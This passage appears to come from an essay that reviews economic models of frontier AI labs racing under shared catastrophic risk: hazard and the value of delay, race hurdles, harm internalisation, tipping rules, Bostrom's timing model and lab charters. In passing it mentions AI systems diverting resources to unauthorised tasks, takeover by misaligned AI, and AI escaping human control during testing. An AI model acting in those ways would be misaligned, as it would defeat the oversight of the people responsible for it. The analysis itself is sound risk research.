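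The more labs there are, the smaller the share of the harm it causes that each lab counts. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models the extreme case, an economy of countless small firms whose AI systems may divert resources to unauthorised tasks. Each owner treats the common risk as given and ignores what its own investment adds to it.

### The hazard and the value of a month

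Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts these features into a model of competing labs. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet, is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

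State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability the lab gains. A year of safety research at the model's usual rate adds 1.03 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, and this cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

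Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

An H of 1.39, for example, gives a probability of 75 percent.

Slower research has two opposite effects on H. It leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, making a catastrophe more likely.

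The value of a month, V, is the net result. It is the cut in cumulative hazard bought by one more month of delay:

V = hazard added by a little more research / months saved by that research

In Gan's main calibration, labs that put half of their compute into capability research have a V of 8.3 percent a month. Extra knowledge removes about 10.8 percent, and longer exposure adds back about 2.6 percent. If every lab took one more month, H would fall by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

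V shrinks as research slows, because the labs have already removed much of the danger. A lab must also cut research deeply to delay its finish by much. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that slows down soon has far more of it, and research speed rises only with the square root of research compute. For example, a lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.

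### The contest and the three hurdles

Each lab in the model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 percent of compute, and customers get what is left. The lab maximizes

survival probability × discount for a late finish × (B + Π × chance of winning)

Every lab that survives is worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month that a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a lab with that lead over each of two rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together. Gan sets Π at three times B, so with three labs the prize's share of the industry's value, π, is one half.

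What does one more month of delay cost a lab if its two rivals don't wait? Discounting takes r, or 0.25 percent of its payoff. The smaller chance of winning takes another κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs, which comes to 2.5 percent. In return, the hazard falls by only V/3, because the other two labs carry on with their own research. The lab accepts the delay if

V/3 ≥ 0.25 + 2.5, or V ≥ 8.25 percent

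In general, a racing lab's hurdle is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a lottery awarded the prize, speed would not affect the chance of winning, and the hurdle would be Nr, or 0.75 percent. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so the hazard drops by the whole of V and no lab falls behind. That lowers the hurdle to r, or 0.25 percent. The racing hurdle is 33 times this 0.25 percent.

| Three labs | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
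|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No reward for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The first row is an input. Its 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. The other rows are results. (The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

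A common rule that limited research to 0.06 percent of compute for almost six years would be hard to keep if labs abroad did not follow it. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays completion by no more than 12 months. Under that rule, research takes 7.7 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

The number of labs also affects the risk. Two racing labs would put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent risk. Four would put everything they could into research and face an 81 percent risk.

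### If every lab counted the harm it adds

Gan computed the table's second row to separate the causes of the race, but it also works as a test of labs that internalize harm. In that row, each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds, as if its rivals' losses were its own. The hurdle falls to a third of its former level, and the risk drops from 75 percent to 33 percent. That drop is about 61 percent of the one a common rule achieves.

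The rest of the gap remains because the labs still compete for the prize. If one lab waits a month and its rivals don't, its lower chance of winning reduces its payoff by 2.5 percent, ten times the loss from discounting. Conscience changes how much weight the lab gives to the danger, but its rivals can still get ahead while it waits.

Labs could close the gap by giving more weight to the hazard from their own research. Suppose each lab gives that hazard w times the weight that a selfish lab does. The hurdle is then 8.25/w. A w of 3 gives the second row of the table, and a w of 33 would bring the labs down to the pace of the common rule even though they still compete. The labs in the second row count only the losses of the three labs. They would reach a w of 33 if they also counted outsiders' losses in full and those losses were about ten times what the labs are worth together, which would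 be a low figure for a catastrophe that threatened all of humanity. The 33 percent therefore describes labs that count only their own industry's losses.

How much of the race is due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If labs count only a third of the hazard they add, removing the reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all of that hazard, removing the reward closes only 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives every private reason for speed, including the reward, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

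### If only one lab holds back

If one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent share while its two rivals remain free to choose, the rivals cut their research from 50 percent of compute to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 61 percent, so their response removes only about 4 points more. In ordinary Cournot markets, by contrast, rivals usually expand when one firm cuts back. With one lab out of contention, each rival already wins about half the time, so another month of head start adds about 2.3 percent to its payoff instead of 2.5, and its hurdle drops to about 7.5 percent.

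This helpful response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs makes a small cut in research, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than 3B and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly 3B, so a small cut has no effect on rivals and only a large one makes them slow down.

Under Gan's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the probability of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to 43 percent. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. The harm-internalizing firm in the two-firm market also lost money while its rival gained, but the difference is much larger here.

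Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If one lab limits itself to 10 percent research, its rivals choose 46 percent and the risk is 68 percent. A common rule of 10 percent would lower the risk to 52 percent.

### If the starting risk is lower

Because many people think 75 percent is far too high, Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and refits the contest so that racing labs again put half of their compute into research.

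| Three labs | Main case | Lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75% | 25% |
| Each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 33% | about 8% |
| No reward for speed | 12% | about 10% |
| Common rule | 6% | 4% |

(Gan's figures for the contest's share of the gap imply the 8 and 10 percent.)

In the lower-risk case, counting harm achieves about 80 percent of what the common rule does, and it lowers the risk slightly more than removing the reward for speed. When research is less dangerous, a weaker incentive is enough to make labs spend half of their compute on it, so the fitted contest is weaker. The racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Counting harm on its own leaves a third of the probability in the lower-risk case and more than two-fifths in the main one, so how much it can do depends on how dangerous the race is to begin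 with.

The model stops fitting when the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because it then predicts that labs would put more than half of their compute into research even with no prize to win. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

### What the race model leaves out

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. Besides the 18 months and the 75 percent, the most important input is a judgement about how quickly safety research reduces risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, strict safety reviews lower the risk to 40 percent, and Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. If safety research were only three-quarters as productive as that implies, racing labs would put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and face an 89 percent risk.

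The length of the takeoff period also matters. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, each month at a given level of capability is so dangerous that moving through quickly avoids a lot of risk. No value of κ then leads the racing labs to choose half of compute. With κ kept at 0.075, they choose the maximum, 95 percent.

Labs in the model cannot choose how much compute to put into safety research. When Gan raises that share from 5 to 25 percent for every lab, racing labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, it would be 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the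 model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

If every lab published its capability research immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also affect the danger from everyone's models. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. Gan treats this case as an ideal because real publication comes late, leaves some findings out and helps foreign rivals.

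The most important omission here is the customer, since neither a lab's revenue from customers nor their consumer surplus enters its objective. This is so even though a lab that cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute has almost 95 percent left for customers. Gan's labs can therefore be selfish or harm-internalizing, but not benefit-valuing. Even the common rule maximizes only the labs' combined value. A full-welfare firm would choose a different rule, because adding social benefits would change the hurdle.

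### When customers count

Gan's paper on the allocation of compute includes the value of what customers receive, but it models a single lab under a regulator instead of a race. The regulator wants to lower the risk without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount. Extra safety research can use compute taken from customers or from capability research.

Safety research reduces the lab's harm as the filter reduced the factory's. But while the filter removes only current smoke, safety knowledge also protects every later model, so it does the most good early. Suppose customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period. If safety research gets a constant share of compute, that sacrifice raises the share from 5 to 14.8 percent and lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent, without delaying any capability. If the lab instead does most of the work early,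 starting with more than a third of its compute, the risk falls to 51 percent, again with no delay.

Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time but makes customers wait for better models. Customers may also wait for more compute, because a lab can give them its research chips once the research is finished. If all of those chips can serve customers, their share of compute would rise from 45 to 95 percent, and they would lose less by giving up some compute now than by waiting. If none can, their share would stay at 45 percent, and they would lose less if the lab reduced risk by taking compute from capability research. The better option for customers changes when their share after completion would be about 64 percent.

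It also depends on how much of its compute the lab already uses for research. If that share is more than 64 percent, cutting it by one percentage point delays the lab so little that the compute should come from research, even if customers could use every freed chip. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could still be below 64 percent.

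### When greater ruin does not deter

In Gan's race, the danger gives even a selfish lab some reason to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can. Deployment costs I, and the AI turns out to be safe with probability p. If it is safe, the first to deploy gains V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose D. In the simplest case, the expected payoffs are

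deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from ruin is the same on both lines, so it cancels. A player prefers to go first whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose p is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 100. Each player would rather deploy than follow once the AI is worth more than 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 35. At a V of 20, the first to deploy expects to lose 12 and the other expects to lose 20, so both rush to be first. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If D rises to 400, the upper limit rises to 110 and the lower one stays at 10. (The published proof subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the region does widen.)

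The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with the same risk. Restraint then does not reduce the risk, just as a firm's cut does not reduce total output in a market where rivals replace all of it. In Gan's model, each lab's research adds its own danger, so a lab that slows down removes some of that danger whatever the others do. Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race in which two labs have nearly identical systems ready, while Gan's fits the years before. Tan draws a similar contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and a large enough shared danger can make mutual restraint stable.

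A harm-internalizing lab can escape the suicide region only if it gives extra weight to ruin that its own system causes. If it cares equally about ruin whoever causes it, counting outsiders' losses makes D larger, but D still cancels. Extra weight on ruin from its own system adds a term to the first line only. With an extra loss of 100 for causing the catastrophe itself, the lab in the example would not deploy until V reached 35. Tan's proposal to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage works in the same way. This differs from the town with two smoking factories, where a firm held back more when it counted the whole industry's harm.

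Concern about ruin can even make a lab deploy sooner. Suppose a lab believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with only 0.7. When D is 100, going first has an extra value of 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". That exceeds the cost of 8, so the lab would deploy even an AI worth nothing to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. The premium grows with D, so such a lab deploys sooner if it fears catastrophe more.

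Tan's result concerns the severity of the catastrophe, not its likelihood. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, players wait until V exceeds 20 instead of 10, because an unsafe system also fails to win the prize.

### When danger makes rivals slow down

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let each firm divide its resources between speed and safety, which Gan's main model does not allow. When more firms share the same total resources, each shifts towards speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The researchers are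 more hopeful than Tan about restraint, because they expect competitors to slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

Labs can also watch each other and respond. Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety measures improve at a constant speed g, where 1 is the fastest that either firm can develop. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

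A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g when it races than when it keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if neither does. If its rival will race anyway, a firm adds (1 − g)α to its profit growth by racing too. These two gains are the boundaries between the outcomes, and they equal 0.5 and 1 when α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

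| Hazard per unit of time | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | pacing, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

In the middle range, each firm will keep pace with safety if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects a race. Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of the losses to society. Concern for these losses that is too weak to stop a race in Gan's model might therefore be enough here, if it moves two firms out of the range where they can only race.

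Pacing also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. When a lab can hide a new model until deployment, a long enough delay makes secret racing profitable unless the hazard is high. An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. Both stop by a definite point if each sees immediately that the other has stopped, but they may race until a disaster occurs if they find out slowly.

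A firm also may not trust its rival to ever stop. If that fear is strong enough, both firms race to disaster even if both would have been willing to stop. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

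## How much must delay reduce the risk before a lab that values both should slow down?

Gan's common rule sets the threshold for delay at the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, because it includes only the labs' own value. A lab that also counts what AI could do for everyone else has more to lose by waiting, because some of the people who would have benefited will die in the meantime.

### A tipping rule for delay

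Suppose all the labs follow one schedule and finish after T months. If the finished AI is worth G to the world and a catastrophe leaves nothing, the expected value of the schedule is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × G

Finishing a month later changes all three factors. The cumulative hazard H falls by V, the value of a month, so the chance of survival rises by a share V. Discounting takes away a share r. The good outcome itself shrinks by a share ℓ, because the people who die during that month never see it. The delay is worthwhile if

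V > r + ℓ

This rule extends Gan's condition, in which ℓ is zero, and is not a published result. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives an earlier, similar rule. It compares the one-off danger of launching superintelligence with the background danger that humanity faces without it. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

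For ordinary output, the level at which harm outweighed benefit depended on the ratio of α to β. For delay, the weights mostly cancel, because a catastrophe destroys the same good outcome that delay postpones. If a lab regarded causing a catastrophe as a further loss as large as G, it would count each cut in hazard twice, and the cut needed to justify delay would be at most half as large.

The rule does not include the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a lab puts the risk at 90 percent whether it launches this year or next. If it waits, it loses a year of benefits and the chance of survival stays at 10 percent. The lab may have good reason never to build the AI, but it has no reason to delay building it. In Gan's model, waiting without learning would even raise the risk.

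The level of risk still matters indirectly. Delay cannot remove more hazard than there is, so a small risk limits V. A cut of one percentage point is also worth more when the risk is high. Lowering the risk from 75 to 74 percent raises the chance of survival from 25 to 26 percent, a relative gain of 4 percent, while lowering it from 10 to 9 percent raises that chance from 90 to 91 percent, a relative gain of only 1.1 percent.

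### What a month of waiting costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 5.2 million a month, or 0.06 percent of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. If AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it was finished, a month's delay would mean that 0.06 percent of the people now alive would die before they could benefit from it.

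| What the lab counts | Loss from a month's wait (ℓ) | Hurdle with no discounting | Hurdle with r at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, if AI prevents all deaths | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.31% |
| People now alive, if AI prevents one death in ten | 0.006% | 0.006% | 0.26% |
| All generations for the next million years | under 0.0001% | almost zero | does not apply |

The last row has no discounted hurdle because a lab that counts future generations equally would not discount them. For such a lab, a month is a tiny part of what is at stake, so almost any real gain in safety justifies waiting. But if AI would also protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, ℓ should also include the monthly chance that one of them destroys it. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year would add about 0.008 percent a month.

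When AI's benefits are smaller, a smaller reduction in risk is also enough to justify delay. A catastrophe would take people's ordinary lives as well as whatever AI adds to them. Delay helps protect those lives, and the less AI adds, the less the lab loses by waiting.

Gan's values for V at full speed are 8.3 percent a month in the main case and 1.7 percent in the lower-risk case, both far above all of these hurdles. Even with discounting, the death rate would have to be almost 130 times the actual rate to justify full speed in the main case, and about 23 times in the lower-risk case.

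By interpolation between Gan's results, counting the lives of everyone now alive shortens the best takeoff period from 69 months to about 66, or from about 48 months to 45 in the lower-risk case. Compared with the 18 months of a full-speed race, a 66-month takeoff would mean about 250 million more deaths from ordinary causes, if AI could have prevented them all. It would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 7 percent, saving 5.7 billion lives on average. These figures depend on Gan's assumption about how quickly safety research works, and less productive research would reverse the advice to slow down long before the death toll from delay did.

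When a lab waits alone, its delay cuts the hazard by only a third as much, but its rivals would still bring the cures at the usual time, so patients would lose little or nothing. The lab would mainly lose its own chance at the prize. The public case for one lab's restraint can therefore be strong even when its effect on the risk is small.

### Growth against extinction

Several economists have asked how much risk AI's benefits could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year of use and carries a fixed yearly chance of human extinction. It is worth using for another year as long as

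chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in consumption

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. Jones then multiplies this ratio by the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 1 percent, the result is 6 percent and the AI is worth using. If it is 2 percent, the result is 12 percent and society should not start using the AI.

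When society should stop using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a fixed ceiling. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent and γ at 1, Jones finds that society should use the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

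Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent a year, and AI may also cut mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The third column below gives the highest extinction risk that Jones finds worth taking.

| γ | Does AI halve mortality? | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Cost of waiting one year |
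|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | no | 35% | 0.7% |
| 1.01 | yes | 57% | 1.1% |
| 2 | no | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | yes | 29% | 0.7% |
| 3 | no | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | yes | 26.5% | 0.6% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on well-being does not limit their value. Extra consumption means little to someone who is already rich, but an extra century of life is directly comparable to the life that person might lose. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent when γ is 2 and mortality stays the same.

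The obvious weakness of Jones's model is that society can only take the gamble now or refuse it for ever. Jones acknowledges in the conclusion that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk, and that the calculations apply once the risk can fall no further. The last column of the table adds the option of waiting to the same formulas. It gives the share of the good outcome's value that society would lose by waiting a year when the risk is small, and this share is lower at higher risks. With γ at 2 and longer lives, society should accept a 29 percent risk rather than give up AI for ever, but it should wait a year if that would cut the risk by just 0.7 percent.

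The same distinction applies to future generations. When Jones discounts the future less, the highest acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, but rises to about 91 percent if AI also halves mortality, because so many future people would live longer. Those people would benefit almost as much from an AI that arrived a year later, so the higher limit gives little reason to hurry. By the same calculation, a year's wait would reduce the benefit by at most about 0.5 percent.

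Tom Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to allow pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code used to choose the best pause. In the corrected version, society should pause in some cases after all.

The limits in Jones's model also depend on yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, which Jones describes as "completely made up". The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones notes that this view could lead to lower limits.

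### Waiting for information

Delay can also help by revealing whether a technology is dangerous, even if nobody makes it safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

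The example starts with a 20 percent chance that such a disaster will ever happen. If it is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage in each industry is then one to five times what the industry produces with the new technology, and half of the industries using it cannot go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is still to come, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

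The best plan is to adopt slowly, beginning with the industries where the damage would be smallest. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, if the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, the first industries adopt after about 18 years and the last after about 43. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, the first adopt after about 9 years but the last only after about 59. Faster growth slows the later stages because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because the distant future becomes a larger part of the total value, so the years lost at the start matter less.

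Firms in this model move too fast if they count only part of the damage they could cause. In one illustration, a firm that could cause social damage of 4 counts 2, and one that could cause 5 counts about 2.2. With the new technology growing at 2.6 percent, the last industries adopt it after about 31 years instead of 43. A tax that covers the uncounted damage restores the best schedule, but it has to vary by industry if the firms that could cause the most damage count the smallest share of it.

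These long delays depend on the model's assumption that society learns at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does, which is hard to defend for AI. If people discover harms mainly by using a technology, they learn little by waiting, and the probability of disaster would still be close to 20 percent after decades of caution. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widely used. They also accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few industries.

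Caution may also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024), who studies the best rate of AI adoption when harms are uncertain, cites evidence that implant patenting fell 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law.

The damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's example is large but does not destroy the economy. Their result therefore supports slow and reversible deployment of AI more directly than it supports slow research. An AI that could escape human control during testing would be dangerous before any industry adopted it.

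### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares superintelligence to an operation on a patient with a fatal disease. Waiting for a better surgeon makes the operation safer, but the patient may die first. He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes badly, everyone dies. If it goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

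When the only choice is now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets society choose the date. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and s the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best date shows that society should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

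(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

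(The cuts are proportional, so 10 percent a year takes a risk of 50 percent down to 45 percent.)

A person who faces a 50 percent risk of death should launch at once if safety work removes 1 percent of the risk each year, but wait more than nine years if it removes 10 percent. If safety work reduces the risk even faster, the wait is shorter because the work is finished sooner.

In the tipping rule, a higher discount rate is a reason to hurry, but in Bostrom's model a rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. This is because Bostrom also counts the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. At 3 percent, the good outcome is worth only about 33 years of life, so an ordinary month is worth about 0.26 percent of it, which cancels the monthly discount of 0.25 percent. The tipping rule leaves this gain out, so it slightly favours speed. The gain matters less if life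 after superintelligence is much better than life now. According to the appendix of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 11.3-year wait shrinks to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good, and to 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good.

The model's simplified death rate shortens the waits considerably. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 die every year, starting immediately. That would be more than 200 million deaths a year, whereas the actual 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or 0.75 percent of the population. Real death rates start lower because much of the world is young, and they rise as people age.

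For short delays, Bostrom's model therefore overstates the deaths more than threefold. With the actual death rate and a 10 percent yearly cut in the risk, society should launch when the risk falls to about 6 percent, rather than the model's 19 percent. A society facing a 15 percent risk would launch at once in the model but should wait several years. The correction shrinks for very long delays, as today's population grows old.

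In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety work progresses moderately before the finished system exists, very rapidly in the first weeks or months after researchers can study it, and more slowly after that. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan, by contrast, finds that safety research does the most good early. The value of a month of delay may therefore depend heavily on when it comes, and neither model is based on data about this.

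Bostrom stresses that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. A badly designed pause could push development to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. A leading lab that uses up its head start on extra precautions avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom estimates that the leader's head start is now only a few months.

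In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the premises of Bostrom's analysis. He objects that it leaves out everyone not yet born, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to the study of extinction. It also assumes that people want to maximize their years of healthy life, while most would not accept a large chance of imminent death in exchange for living to 1,000. The analysis does not mention consent either, and Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

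A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concedes the first point. It describes the focus on existing people as one part of a more plausible moral view, worth studying separately, rather than as the correct view overall. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it limits what a lab can conclude from the results. Of the views in the table of hurdles, the one that counts only people now alive gives the strongest case for speed, and even under that view, waiting is better when safety work is productive. The reply does not address the objection about consent, which no calculation of life expectancy could answer.

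### Why estimates of the danger do not settle the matter

Estimates of the danger range from a few percent to near certainty. Gan cites a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2025, in which the median answers were 5 to 10 percent. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the risk at 75 percent if takeoff happens with almost no safety effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain.

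These people were not all answering the same question. Greenblatt assumed a rapid takeoff with little safety work, while Samotsvety's forecast covers every way AI might develop this century. A takeover also differs from the extinction in Bostrom's model, because it might leave many people alive.

Whether a lab should wait depends on how productive safety research is, as well as on the risk at full speed. Suppose that risk is 75 percent. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, delay makes a catastrophe less likely. If it is only a fifth as productive, delay makes a catastrophe more likely, because the extra knowledge removes about 2.2 percent a month while the longer exposure adds 2.6 percent.

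A lab that puts the risk at 10 percent may have a better reason to slow down than the second of those labs. If delay removes the same proportion of the risk as in Gan's main case, a month's delay lowers it by about 0.6 percentage points, twice the 0.31 points needed to justify the delay for a lab that discounts at 3 percent a year. On the same assumption, slowing down from full speed is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 5 percent for a lab that discounts at this rate, or about 1 percent for a lab that does not discount. The survey medians are therefore close to the first threshold and well above the second.

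To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, a person needs to estimate the risk both now and after the delay. The table shows how low the later risk must be to justify everyone waiting a year, assuming that AI would prevent all deaths and that only people now alive count.

| Risk without delay | A year's wait pays if the risk falls below (3% discounting) | A year's wait pays if the risk falls below (no discounting) |
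|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| 25% | 22.1% | 24.4% |
| 75% | 74.0% | 74.8% |

The surveys and forecasts that Gan cites supply only the first column. The AI Futures Project's example does give a pair of figures, 75 percent without strict safety reviews and 40 percent with them, but both are the forecasters' judgement. If a 12-month delay achieved the same reduction, as Gan assumes, it would cut the hazard by about 7 percent a month, more than 20 times the discounted hurdle.

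## Which model fits what AI labs say and do?

To apply the rule for delay, a lab would need numbers for how much a month of waiting reduces the hazard and how much it hurts the people AI would help. The leading labs' statements of purpose contain neither number. They consist of promises, most of which are about either benefit or harm.

### What the labs have put in writing

The longest of these statements is the Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018. In April 2026 the company added principles in which it promises "universal prosperity", according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. Anthropic pledges in its regulatory filings to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity through the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

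| Text | Promise | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI that benefits all of humanity | benefit |
| | No uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | harm |
| | Research to make AGI safe | harm |
| | To stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and assist it | harm |
| | To stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | neither |
| | To cooperate with other institutions | neither |
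| OpenAI's 2026 principles | Universal prosperity | benefit |
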